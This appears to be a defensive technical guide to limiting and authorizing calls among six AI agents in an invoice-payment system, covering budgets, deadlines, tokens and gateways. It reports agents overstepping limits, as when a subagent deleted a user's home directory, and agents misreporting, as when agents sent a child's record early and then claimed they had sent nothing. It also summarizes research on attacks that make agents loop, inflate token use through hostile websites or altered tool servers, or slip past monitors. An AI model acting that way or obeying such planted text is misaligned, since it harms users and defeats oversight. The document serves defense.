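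The test script should use IP addresses instead of names, because a failed name lookup looks like a blocked connection. It should try TCP connections instead of "ping", because network plugins differ in how they handle ping. A "connection refused" error often means that the request reached the other machine but no program was listening, so it should be investigated before the route is counted as blocked. The tests should run from inside the models' own pods, or from pods with the same namespace, labels and network settings.

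The operator should repeat the test plan after any change to the policies, the plugin, the nodes or the firewalls, and should also run it from pods that have just started. Kubernetes network policies don't log connections, but some platforms do. On GKE, the operator can log every allowed or denied connection, and a test run should produce a logged denial for each blocked pair inside the cluster. If a denial like this appears when no test is running, either a developer has given an agent the wrong address or something in an agent's input has led it to try a direct call.

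## Limiting what one model can consume through another

With the direct routes closed, every call between models passes through the broker, but permitted calls can still do damage if they are too numerous or too large. For example, the planner is allowed to call the reviewer, but a thousand calls for one invoice would tie up the inference server and run up the bill. Most of the computation happens where the reviewer's language model runs, so restricting the planner's own machine would not help.

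### From one request to 781 invocations

Suppose each of the six models may call the other five, and every model that receives a call makes all five calls in turn. The first model makes five calls, the models it called make 25, and the next two rounds add 125 and 625. To a depth of four calls, one request causes

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 invocations.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers bill by the token. At 4,000 tokens per invocation, the request uses 3.124 million tokens. At an assumed price of 5 euros per million tokens, handling this invoice costs 15.62 euros.

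The call map permits only seven of the 30 pairs. If the models make each permitted call once, the total is 8 invocations, including the planner's own, which use 32,000 tokens and cost 16 cents. The designer should base the limits on this total. Adding 50% for retries gives limits of 12 invocations and 48,000 tokens per invoice, about 1/65 of the worst case.

The map alone doesn't enforce these numbers. It limits chains to two calls, but the planner can still call the document reader repeatedly. Retries also multiply along a chain. Suppose the planner tries a call to the reviewer up to three times, the reviewer does the same with the database model, and the database model does the same with its inference server. One step of the job can then cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the server, most of them when the server is already overloaded or failing. It is safer to let only one layer retry.

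### Loops without an attacker

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their scanner reported 74, and they confirmed 68 of these by hand. Seventeen were retries without a limit, and 14 were conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns. The confirmed loops were in 47 projects, under 1 percent of those searched, but the scanner finds only loops that are visible in the code.

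One loop was in an NVIDIA sample program for a virtual assistant. When the model returned an empty answer, the program added a request for "a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. Nothing limited the number of attempts, and every attempt sent a longer conversation than the last.

Popular agent frameworks have settings that stop loops, but developers leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues point out that a turn limit on an inner agent does not limit an outer loop that keeps starting that agent. If the reviewer is allowed ten turns and the planner keeps calling it, the reviewer's count restarts from zero with each call. The broker should therefore count calls for the whole invoice, across all the models.

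### Attacks that spread loops or inflate the bill

In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a message that makes an agent repeat it to itself and pass it on to its neighbours, which then do the same. They tested it in the frameworks AutoGen and Camel with four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each configuration ten times, starting from a random agent, and counted an agent as blocked once it did nothing but repeat the message.

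The attack blocked 63 to 100 percent of agents in groups of three, depending on the model and framework, and 30 to 92 percent in groups of ten. A cruder attack told agents to repeat their last action 100 times and ask others to do the same. It blocked 31 to 64 percent of agents in groups of ten, and did slightly better than the new attack in two of the eight combinations. In a star, the arrangement closest to the invoice system, the new attack blocked 92 to 98 percent. The models tested are old, and newer ones may ignore such a message.

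Later attacks disguise the loop as part of the work. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes one that uses two hostile websites. The first gets an agent to reveal its role, and the second presents a false rule that two roles must verify the result. A shopping agent then delegates to a research agent, which delegates back, until the run uses up its permitted steps and crashes. As the agents summarize the rule for one another, they drop the fact that it came from a website, and it begins to look like a system requirement.

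The invoice map rules out this circle, because no model can call back up the chain. But a compromised document reader could still answer every request by telling the planner to send the invoice again. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tricks in a system without an orchestrator, where each agent does part of a task and passes on the rest. The malicious agent could keep asking for a task back, pad it with useless text or always pass it to the least capable agent. One such agent raised token use by up to 7.7 times and running time by up to 3.2 times in tests with GPT-6.1 Sol and a Qwen3.8 model.

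The largest increase came from altered tool servers. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the text of MCP tool servers so that each one required the agent to send a long list of numbers, reported progress and requested another call. After several rounds, the server returned the correct result. In tests with six models on 464 queries, average output rose at least 65-fold. For Mistral Large on one set of queries, it rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. The agents still solved 76 to 96 percent of the tasks while producing the extra output, compared with 84 to 100 percent normally. A normal job sharing the same hardware ran at about half its usual speed.

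Checking the answers would not reveal this attack, and monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3 percent of cases. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped the cost, but the attack usually still succeeded, using as much of the allowance as it could. With a limit of 48,000 tokens per invoice, an attacker can still raise the cost of each invoice from 16 cents to 24. The attacker can then send more invoices, so the company also has to limit how many it processes for each supplier in an hour.

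All these experiments ran in test systems, and the tool-server attack ran in a simulator with simple one-tool tasks. The multipliers are weak evidence of how much an attack on a real company would cost.

### What cluster quotas can limit

According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, a ResourceQuota limits what a whole namespace can use, such as processors, memory and the number of pods. A LimitRange sets bounds for each pod or container. Microsoft's *Resource Quotas & Limit Ranges* gives an example quota of ten pods, which together may reserve up to four processors and 8 GiB of memory and have limits totaling at most eight processors and 16 GiB.

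Kubernetes places pods on nodes according to what they reserve, so several pods with memory limits far above their reservations can exhaust a node's memory if they use much more than they reserved. A sample LimitRange in OpenStack's *Resource Management* caps a pod's memory limit at ten times its reservation.

In the invoice system, the code writer needs these controls most. A quota of four pods allows its agent and three microVMs, so a criminal who mails a thousand odd files can't fill the nodes of the public zone. Kubernetes rejects a pod that would exceed the quota instead of queueing it, but add-on software such as Kueue can hold the job until there is room. A quota can also cap how many GPUs a namespace requests, and priority classes determine which pods Kubernetes places first when space is short. The inference server should have a higher priority than file conversions.

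According to *Kubernetes ResourceQuota and LimitRange*, both controls are on by default but have no effect until an operator creates a quota or a range. Lowering a quota during an attack affects only new resources, so the operator has to delete the running pods to stop them.

Cluster quotas don't limit how many calls one model makes to another. A planner that sends a thousand requests and waits for the replies uses hardly any processor time in its own namespace. The work happens on the inference server's GPUs or at an outside provider, where the planner's quota does not apply.

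### What the broker should limit

The broker can attach limits to each job, which in this system means one invoice.

| Limit | Value per invoice | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Invocations | 12 | The same call over and over |
| Tokens | 48,000 | Padded requests and very long replies |
| Money | 25 cents | Routine work on an expensive model |
| Calls at the same time | 2 | One invoice that occupies the inference server |
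| Call depth | 2 | Chains longer than the map intends |
| Total time | 3 minutes | A slow loop that stays within the other limits |

The limits on money, simultaneous calls and time are assumptions to replace with measurements. The depth limit comes from the map and never blocks legitimate work. It takes effect only if someone has added a call to the map by mistake.

These are fixed amounts that end with the job. For traffic over time, such as all invoices from one supplier or all calls from the reviewer to the payment agent, brokers commonly use the token-bucket algorithm. Its tokens are permits and have nothing to do with text. A bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* permits per unit of time until it is full. Each call removes one, and the broker refuses or delays a call when the bucket is empty. In any period *t*, the number of calls is at most

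*b* + *r* × *t*.

Suppose the bucket for payment orders holds 20 permits and gains 30 per hour. The reviewer can send 20 orders at once when the bucket is full, but no more than 20 + 30 = 50 in any hour. The bucket still permits up to 740 orders in 24 hours, so a limit on the rate can't replace a limit on the job. The broker can limit text the same way by filling the bucket with tokens of text and removing as many as each call uses.

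Keeping these counts in one place also shows what each invoice costs to process. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that total costs become impossible to attribute when a system mixes agent frameworks, because each framework counts differently. A broker that records the invoice number with every call avoids this problem for the traffic it relays, which may include requests to language models.

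### Reserving tokens before a call

The broker can count the tokens in a request before forwarding it, but it can't know the length of the reply until the model finishes. If the broker checks total usage against the limit only between calls, a single call can far exceed the limit. In a test reported in *Agent Contracts* (2026), a runaway agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it.

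Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, solve this by reserving an upper estimate and correcting it afterwards:

1. The gateway, which does the broker's work here, counts the request's tokens and adds the longest reply it will allow, plus a small margin for counting errors.
2. It sets that amount aside from the budget. If the budget is too small, it does not send the request.
3. It forwards the request, and the inference server cuts off any reply at the permitted length.
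4. It charges what the call really used and returns the rest to the budget.

For a request of 3,000 tokens and a reply of at most 1,000, the broker reserves 4,000 tokens from the budget. If the reply takes only 400, the broker deducts 3,400 and releases the other 600. The reservation also keeps simultaneous calls from exceeding the budget. Without it, if 5,000 tokens were left, two such calls could each pass a check of the remaining budget and together use 8,000. Once the first call has reserved its 4,000, the second has to wait.

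If the connection breaks after step 3, the broker keeps the reservation until it can determine how many tokens the call used. Failed calls also count toward the limit, because the provider bills for them. The method guarantees the limit only if the inference server enforces the maximum length. It also reserves more tokens than most calls need, so the maximum should suit the task. The document reader returns a name, an amount and an account number, so 200 tokens are plenty.

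Even for finished calls, token counts vary by provider, because some include tokens from the prompt cache and others leave them out. The proxy agentgateway used to pass on each provider's figure, so the same prompt could count differently depending on who served it. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, it has included cached tokens for every provider since version 1.5. Limits that operators had set using Anthropic's or Amazon Bedrock's lower counts now run out sooner. The change did not affect cost figures, because agentgateway already priced cached tokens separately, so operators have good reason to limit spending as well as tokens.

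### Dividing one budget among six models

When a model passes on work, it has to pass on part of its own budget, or each new call would create new money. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the rule for a model *A* with budget *B*<sub>A</sub> and own costs *c*<sub>A</sub>:

*c*<sub>A</sub> + the sum of the budgets *A* gives to others ≤ *B*<sub>A</sub>.

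If every model obeys this, the whole job stays within the first model's budget, however often a model retries, because retries draw on the same amount. Ordinary code can check the division before any model runs. For the invoice, the 32,000 tokens divide as follows:

| Model called by the planner | Its own work | Passed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 4,000 | None | 4,000 |
| Database model | 4,000 | None | 4,000 |
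| Code writer | 4,000 | 4,000 to the database model | 8,000 |
| Reviewer | 4,000 | 4,000 each to the database model and the payment agent | 12,000 |

These add up to 28,000, and the planner keeps 4,000. The other 16,000 of the 48,000 form a shared reserve for retries. Most invoices don't need the code writer, and its unused share returns to the planner's budget.

The broker should keep the budget accounts itself and send only a job identifier in each message. If the message carried the budget as a number, a manipulated model could write a larger one. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) examines what happens when messages arrive twice or a process crashes halfway. If the receiver treats the number as permission to spend, a duplicated message doubles the budget. In the system by Chen and colleagues, each subtask receives its budget once, and restarting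 or renaming an agent does not produce another.

### When the limits are too tight

Chen and colleagues compared their system with one that had the same task plan but none of these controls, mostly on customer-service tasks. Without an attack, both completed 76 percent of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash and used almost the same number of tokens. Results under the heaviest version of each attack varied widely:

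| Attack | Tokens without the controls | Tokens with them | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large tool results | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% |
| Useless text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% |

In the second case, the controls also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, from 57 percent to 43 percent. A limit applies equally to wasted tokens and to tokens that a long task needs. *OTora* (2026) describes an attack that makes agents more than ten times slower while their answers stay correct. It reports the same conflict between stopping such attacks and allowing hard but legitimate tasks.

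A reserve for retries helps. In the system by Chen and colleagues, an interrupted subtask can resume from its last verified state by drawing on a reserve that all subtasks share and that cannot be refilled. This option raised the share of tasks the agents completed under attack from 21 to 31 percent to 55 to 64 percent. The invoice company should measure how much legitimate invoices consume over a few weeks and set the limit at a level that, say, 99 percent of them stay below. The rest go to an employee, who can approve a larger budget.

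Limits can also distribute capacity unfairly. Suppose the database model accepts 60 calls per hour across all callers. An attacker could send a flood of odd files that leads the code writer to use up all 60, and the reviewer could not check any invoice until the bucket refilled. The attacker could thus stop payments by exploiting a limit meant to control costs. Separate buckets for each caller prevent this, but some capacity stays idle when one caller has nothing to do. The broker can lend out idle capacity as long as it keeps a minimum for the reviewer.

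Refused calls may cause a retry storm. If a hundred jobs reach a limit in the same minute and all retry exactly 60 seconds later, they collide again. The caller's code should wait a random time before retrying and double the wait after each failure. Telling callers when to retry also helps; for example, agentgateway sends the remaining allowance and the reset time with every rate-limited response. Ordinary code should handle these refusals, because a language model that reads "limit reached" may look for another way to do the work.

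Operators should test each limit by exceeding it on purpose. Earlier versions of agentgateway for Kubernetes accepted a connection timeout setting that had no effect.

### Passing a deadline down the chain

Time must be limited like tokens, but it can't be divided into separate accounts because it runs for all models at once. Suppose the system has 180 seconds to process an invoice, and the planner calls the reviewer after 100. The broker gives the reviewer the remaining 80 seconds. The reviewer keeps 10 for its own decision and gives the database model at most 70. If every call instead had a fixed timeout of 120 seconds, the reviewer could keep working until second 220, 40 seconds after the planner had stopped waiting.

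The broker stores the deadline by its own clock and sends each model the number of seconds left, since clocks in the two clusters may differ. After the deadline, it refuses new calls and cancels those still running, so no model keeps working on an abandoned invoice.

Payments are an exception because cancelling the call does not reverse the transfer. If the deadline passes during a transfer, the broker has to treat the result as unknown and query the bank tool to find out whether an order with that nonce went through before anyone retries. The broker should also refuse to start a payment when less time remains than a transfer normally takes.

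## How the broker identifies callers and grants permission

The broker can enforce its limits and call map only if it can identify the calling program. A program that could impersonate the reviewer could use up all 20 permits for payment orders at once and send every payment to a stranger. A network address does not reliably identify the caller, so the broker requires each call to include proof of which program is calling and a delegation token that states what that program may do in the current job.

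### One payment order from the reviewer to the payment agent

Suppose the reviewer has approved invoice 1187, for 4,200 euros, and now orders the payment.

1. The reviewer's program opens a connection to the broker. Both sides prove their identity with certificates, and the broker reads the caller's name from the reviewer's certificate.
2. The program sends the order with its delegation token. The broker checks that the token is genuine, still valid and issued to this caller.
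3. The broker looks up whether the reviewer may order payments at all, compares the invoice number and amount with the token, and checks the job's limits.
4. It issues a new token for the payment agent, which permits one transfer of 4,200 euros. Ordinary code takes the account number from the supplier's record.
5. It opens its own connection to the payment agent, again with certificates on both sides, and forwards the order with the new token.
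6. The payment agent's bank tool makes the transfer if the amount and account match the token. The broker returns the result to the reviewer.

If a check in steps 1 to 3 fails, the broker refuses the call and the payment agent never receives it.

### Proof of identity with mutual TLS and SPIFFE

In mutual TLS, both sides of a connection prove their identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a public key. When a browser opens a secure web page, only the site does this. Each side signs data from the current connection with the private key that matches its certificate. The other side checks that signature and confirms that an authority it trusts signed the certificate. An attacker can't use a copied certificate without the private key, which is never sent over the network. The same exchange sets up the encryption.

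SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs and giving them such credentials. A name has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/workload`, so the reviewer could be named `spiffe://invoices.example/reviewer`. All programs in a trust domain get their certificates from the same authority.

Issuing the first certificate is difficult because the program has no secret yet with which to prove its identity. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, runs a helper program on every node. The reviewer's program connects to the helper through a local socket, which other machines can't reach. The helper identifies the connecting process through the operating system, looks up its pod and service account in Kubernetes, and issues the matching certificate. It also replaces certificates before they expire, so nobody has to store a password in a settings file.

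The proof is therefore only as trustworthy as the machine the program runs on. An attacker who takes over a node's kernel can obtain the identity of every program on that node, which is another reason to keep the reviewer off the public zone's nodes. In Kubernetes, anyone who can start a pod in the reviewer's namespace under its service account can get the reviewer's certificate without bypassing any security controls. The code writer's microVMs should have no access to the socket.

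An access rule can identify a caller by a SPIFFE name even if nobody checked a certificate. Kube Agentic Networking's *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking* describes an experimental Kubernetes interface that lets an implementation derive the name from a mutual TLS certificate, a token in the request, or a table that maps pod addresses to names. The table is the weakest of these methods, so a designer should find out which one a product uses.

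A certificate also carries no information about the model's state. The reviewer has the same name and key after reading a hostile invoice as it had before.

### What a delegation token adds

If the broker checked only identity, the reviewer could order payment of any invoice at any time. Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of such standing access with a case from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the damage to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the request had never authorized. The subagent had far more access than its task required, though nobody had forged an identity.

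In the invoice system, the finance manager signs a standing grant to process supplier invoices of up to 10,000 euros each. The broker derives the tokens for each invoice from it:

| Holder | What the token permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Assign the steps for invoice 1187 | 180 seconds, the job's time limit |
| Reviewer | Fetch the order for invoice 1187, and order one payment of at most 10,000 euros for it | Until the job's deadline |
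| Payment agent | One transfer of 4,200 euros to the supplier's recorded account | 30 seconds |

The broker can create these tokens by token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 defines for OAuth. OAuth lets a person allow an app to read their calendar, for example, without giving it their password. The app receives an access token that covers only certain actions. In a token exchange, a program submits its token and names the service it needs to call and the permissions it needs. The server returns a new token for that service, which can identify both the program and the person it acts for.

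RFC 8693 leaves it to the server whether the new token is narrower than the old one, so the broker has to enforce this itself. If *S*<sub>i</sub> is the set of actions that the token permits after *i* handoffs, the rule is

*S*<sub>0</sub> ⊇ *S*<sub>1</sub> ⊇ *S*<sub>2</sub> ⊇ …

Under this rule, the planner would need permission to pay before it could pass part of its own token to the reviewer, and the call map omits that permission by design. The broker avoids this problem by deriving both tokens directly from the manager's grant. Each token is narrower than the grant, and the planner's contains nothing about payments.

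Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers designed, enforce narrowing without a server. The issuer calculates a code from its secret key *k* and the token's identifier, using the HMAC function that also protects signed messages. Each added restriction produces a new code from the previous one:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, identifier), *s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, restriction 1), *s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, restriction 2).

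The holder receives the identifier, the restrictions and only the last code. It can add a third restriction by calculating *s*<sub>3</sub>. It can't remove the second, because it would need *s*<sub>1</sub>, which it can't work out from *s*<sub>2</sub>. Macaroons suit systems whose agents pass on work without contacting a central service. In the invoice system, every handoff already passes through the broker, and with token exchange the broker can record or refuse each one.

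Another drawback of macaroons for this company is that whoever checks their HMACs needs the secret that created them, and could therefore also create tokens. The bank tool, which runs in a separate account, should instead check public-key signatures, which require no secret to verify.

### Who decides how far a token narrows

Even when a token's permissions can only be reduced, the system still has to decide how far to reduce them. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of deciding this on their MasDrift tasks, in which the user had reserved certain actions.

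In the first, called Chain, every handoff carried a list of permissions that the delegating agent could tighten but not loosen. Forbidden actions fell to at most 0.2 percent of tasks. But the agents could not foresee what the next agent would need, and they tightened the permissions far too much. Depending on the models, Chain blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls the work required, and the share of completed tasks fell by 5 to 36.3 percentage points.

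The alternative, Source, kept one policy outside the chain of agents. A separate authorization agent, also a language model, wrote the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, so information lost between the other agents could not change it. The policy put each tool at one of three levels: allowed now (0), allowed after the user's approval (1) or never allowed (2). For each call, the system also scored whether the details matched the permitted scope (0), might match (1) or did not match (2). The call went through if the higher of the two numbers was 0, needed confirmation if it was 1 and failed if it was 2. In the supplier payments task, the agents could ask the user a question at once, but posting to the general ledger was at level 1, so even a posting that matched the scope scored max(0, 1) = 1 and needed confirmation.

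Source blocked at most 3.5 percent of required calls. With GPT-5.6 Sol leading cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the share of tasks with forbidden actions fell from 12.5 to 2.0 percent, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell only from 7.2 to 5.2 percent. Most of the remaining forbidden actions occurred because the test automatically approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused each request, at most 0.1 percent of tasks had forbidden actions. Task completion fell by a further 5.8 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by at most 1.1 points for the others. The agents in this recalculation could not change their plans after a refusal, so the real drop in completion might be smaller.

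The confirmation matters because an agent's own account can be false. In one healthcare task, agents sent a child's immunization record to a school twice before the nurse had reviewed it, and then reported that they had sent nothing.

None of these tasks included an attacker, and hostile text in a call's details might mislead an authorization agent too. The invoice company's jobs all follow the same pattern, so it can avoid that risk by having a person write the policy once and ordinary code fill in the invoice number and amount.

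### Binding a token to its holder, and withdrawing it

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Someone who finds one in an error log could use it to pay an invoice. To prevent this, the broker can put a fingerprint of the reviewer's certificate or key into the token. A copy sent over a connection with a different certificate then fails because the fingerprints don't match.

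This method, defined in RFC 8705, needs a mutual TLS connection that reaches the broker itself. If a proxy in front of the broker ends the connection and opens a new one, the broker receives the proxy's certificate instead of the reviewer's. DPoP, a newer OAuth method, works in that case because the caller signs a short proof for each request with its private key, and the proof passes through the proxy unchanged.

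Expiry limits how long a stolen token can be used, and revocation can end its use sooner. If an operator discovers that the reviewer is compromised 60 seconds after its token is issued, a token that lasts 180 seconds would remain usable for another two minutes. A broker that checks a revocation list on every call can refuse the token the next time it is used. The broker should also record which token each new one came from, so that withdrawing the manager's grant cancels all tokens derived from it. The payment agent's token is harder to revoke because the bank tool checks it in another account and may not receive the updated list in time, so that token lasts only 30 seconds.

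### The threats and requirements in *Delegation Without Trust*

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tests this kind of broker against four threats, assuming that an attacker controls everything every model writes. Even then, an agent should be unable to exceed the permissions it received, use a stolen credential from another program, or act without leaving a trace.

| Threat | In the invoice system |
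|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A hostile invoice makes the reviewer use its payment permission for the criminal |
| Token theft and replay | A program on the code writer's machine uses a copy of the reviewer's token |
| Privilege escalation through prompt injection | Text in a mail leads the document reader to request access to supplier records |
| Compromised subagent with too much access | A hijacked payment agent uses a credential that also covers salaries |

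They derive eight requirements from these, then read the specifications of nine standards to see which requirements each one meets. The table below also includes their rating of MCP's defaults. Biscuit is a capability token whose permissions holders can narrow, as with a macaroon.

| Requirement | Standards that fully provide it | MCP by default |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |
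| Each handoff can only narrow permissions | Macaroons, Biscuit | No |
| Tokens work only for their holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE and others | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE | Partly |
| Revocation promptly reaches every checkpoint | None | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | None | No |
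| Code outside the model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |

No single standard covers the whole list, so a designer has to combine several. The individual ratings are debatable. For example, Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP twice, once among the frameworks and once among the standards, and the two ratings differ on key changes, revocation and logs.

They also examined three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5. By default, none of the three meets any of the eight requirements or prevents any of the four threats. MCP partly prevents one threat, token theft, because each token is valid for only one server, but it doesn't prevent the other three threats. The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, on which they ran a scripted attack. They only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification of MCP. None of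 the three frameworks claims to control access, so the results reflect a missing feature that developers have to add themselves. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, reached a similar result for LangGraph and two other toolkits.

### How the test broker performed

Their own broker is a Python program of about 160 lines. It stopped all four threats, as well as 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction from a token or using the child of a revoked token. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked subagent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when using one shared bearer token. A decision took about 2.6 microseconds and a token exchange about 5.4.

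The comparison overstates the broker's advantage. The figure of 8,100 comes from the loosest possible arrangement, a single credential valid for everything, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks delegated in the test, so any correct broker would produce it. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the ratio depends on the sizes they chose. They put more weight on the fact that a hijacked agent's reach doesn't grow with the system, which is the better argument for a company that plans to add models.

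The forged tokens reveal little about the cryptography. If the code in a token has 256 bits, a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so all 200,000 forgeries were practically certain to fail. At most, the test could have exposed a cruder fault, such as a program that accepts damaged tokens.

The broker does not fully solve the confused deputy problem, because it only stops a misled agent from acting outside its task. Paying the criminal's invoice is within the reviewer's task unless the token specifies which account number to pay.

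One attack did succeed, in which the attacker presented a stolen token along with the victim's workload identity. The binding compares the token with that identity, so the token was accepted. Dantuluri and Sundi explicitly assume that attackers cannot present the victim's identity. The keys and the nodes that hold them therefore need at least as much protection as the tokens.

The tests used no language model, and nobody has yet connected the broker to the frameworks. The timing covers only the check, run inside one program on a laptop without the network, so it does not measure the full delay of a call. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test.

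### Models may refuse a call but not permit one

The most important of the eight requirements is that code outside the model decides whether to grant permission, because short-lived tokens and clean logs are of little use if a hijacked model can grant itself access.

A model can still contribute to permission decisions as long as it can only add refusals. Google's Agent Gateway, for instance, lets operators write rules in plain language about how agents should use tools. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway applies these rules to an outgoing call only after the ordinary access rules have allowed it. An attacker who deceives such a check can still do only what the access rules permit. At worst, a wrong verdict blocks a legitimate invoice, and an employee has to release it.

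### A policy for the payment order

XAccessPolicy, a policy type in Kube Agentic Networking's interface, can express the rule for this call. It covers only calls to MCP tools, and its developers have left calls between agents for later. The payment agent therefore has to appear as an MCP server with a single tool, here called `pay_invoice`.

```yaml
apiVersion: agentic.networking.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
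kind: XAccessPolicy
metadata:
  name: who-may-order-payments
  namespace: broker
spec:
  targetRefs:
  - group: agentic.networking.x-k8s.io
    kind: XBackend
    name: payment-agent
  action: Allow
  rules:
  - name: reviewer-orders-payment
    source:
      type: ServiceAccount
      serviceAccount:
        name: reviewer
        namespace: reviewer
    authorization:
      type: Inline
      mcp:
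        methods:
        - name: tools/call
          params: ["pay_invoice"]
```

The `targetRefs` field lists what the policy protects. Here it is an XBackend, an entry that describes a server agents call. An XBackend can point to a host outside the cluster, as this one must. The `source` is the reviewer's service account, and the last lines permit one method with one tool. The policy has no rule for the planner, so the gateway refuses the planner's payment orders. By default, a caller without any rule can still connect and list the available tools, so tool names and descriptions should contain nothing confidential.

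The policy doesn't examine the delegation token or the amount. The broker needs further code for both, which the interface allows for by letting a policy hand the decision to an external service. With all the checks in place, the broker and the bank tool handle these attempts as follows:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The document reader orders a payment under its own name | Refused, because the policy admits only the reviewer |
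| A program on another machine presents a copy of the reviewer's token | Refused, because the fingerprint doesn't match the caller's certificate |
| The reviewer uses its token for invoice 1187 to pay invoice 1188 | Refused, because the token covers one invoice |
| The order arrives after the job's deadline | Refused, because the token has expired |
| The reviewer orders 4,200 euros to the criminal's account | No transfer to that account, because the payment agent's token names the recorded one |
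| An attacker on the reviewer's node uses its key and token | Allowed, but only for this invoice and the recorded account |

The reviewer alone can approve a payment under this policy. A company that wants two signers adds a condition that the broker or the bank tool checks in the same way.

### What MCP and A2A check

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July revision, defines it only for servers reached over HTTP. If a client sends a request without a token, the tool server refuses it and can list the permissions (scopes) the client needs. The client then requests a token from an authorization server and must name the tool server the token is for. The tool server must reject tokens issued for any other server.

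According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service must not pass on the token it received and needs a separate token for that service. The broker follows the same rule when it gives the payment agent a new token.

Clients can add scopes to their access over time, which makes it harder to keep tokens narrow. If a token lacks a required scope, the server's response identifies it, and the client can request a new token with its earlier scopes plus the missing one. This works well when a person can approve each addition. In an unattended system, a model misled by an invoice could trigger such requests, so the authorization server should set a fixed maximum set of scopes for each client and refuse requests for any others.

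The July revision also requires clients to check the issuer's name whenever an authorization server's response includes one, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Without this check, an attacker who runs one authorization server could trick a client into handing over a code that a legitimate server had issued.

Many operators don't use these protections. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), in which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues examined 7,973 live servers. More than 40 percent offered their tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

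A2A's written specification requires more. Version 1.0, which the software company AuthZed dates to March 12, 2026, requires an authorization check on every operation. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity services for agents, an agent that asks for a list of tasks gets only those it may see, and the server checks access before any search that might reveal whether a task exists. But A2A does not set the rules for who may do what. Callers send their credentials with the HTTP request, outside the A2A message, and each server decides what an authenticated caller may do, as the vendor article *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes. Two products that support A2A can therefore give the document reader very different permissions.

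Agent cards, which describe how to reach an agent, also need checking. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that a forged card can copy a trusted one and change only the address, so that work goes to the attacker, or it can contain instructions for the model that reads it. A signature stops an outsider from altering the card, but a correctly signed card may still describe an unsafe agent. The invoice system doesn't need to discover agents while it runs, so the operator can store their addresses in the broker and keep the cards away from the models.

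### Which gateways are ready for use

XAccessPolicy's developers tell operators not to use it in production, and Kube Agentic Networking's *API design* describes the interface as an early alpha that could still change significantly. A designer can try out rules with it, but will probably have to rewrite them.

Since version 1.5, released in August 2026, the proxy agentgateway can obtain its own certificate from SPIRE and replace it without a restart, and operators can use a caller's SPIFFE name in their policies. Agentgateway also supports token exchange. Its developers recommend that it terminate the mutual TLS connection itself instead of relying on another proxy to forward the caller's identity.

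Version 1.5 of agentgateway also fixed a serious gap in how it checks tokens. An operator could specify the issuer and audience (intended recipient) that a token must have, but earlier versions compared these values only if the token contained them. A token with no audience passed the check even if the operator had listed permitted audiences. An operator who reads only the settings of an older version would think that the proxy rejects such tokens.

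agentgateway's *Version support* gives October 2, 2026, as the release date of version 1.6 and October 27 for 1.7, so the list includes planned dates. The notes for the standalone edition of 1.6 warn that several defaults change, according to agentgateway.

Google's Agent Gateway is a hosted service, so a company using it doesn't have to run its own broker but is tied to Google's platforms. The gateway gives each agent a SPIFFE name, protects credentials with mutual TLS and DPoP, and blocks outgoing connections unless an access rule permits them. The outgoing checks cover agents on Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. The access rules and the registry of approved destinations are not available for calls from outside clients.

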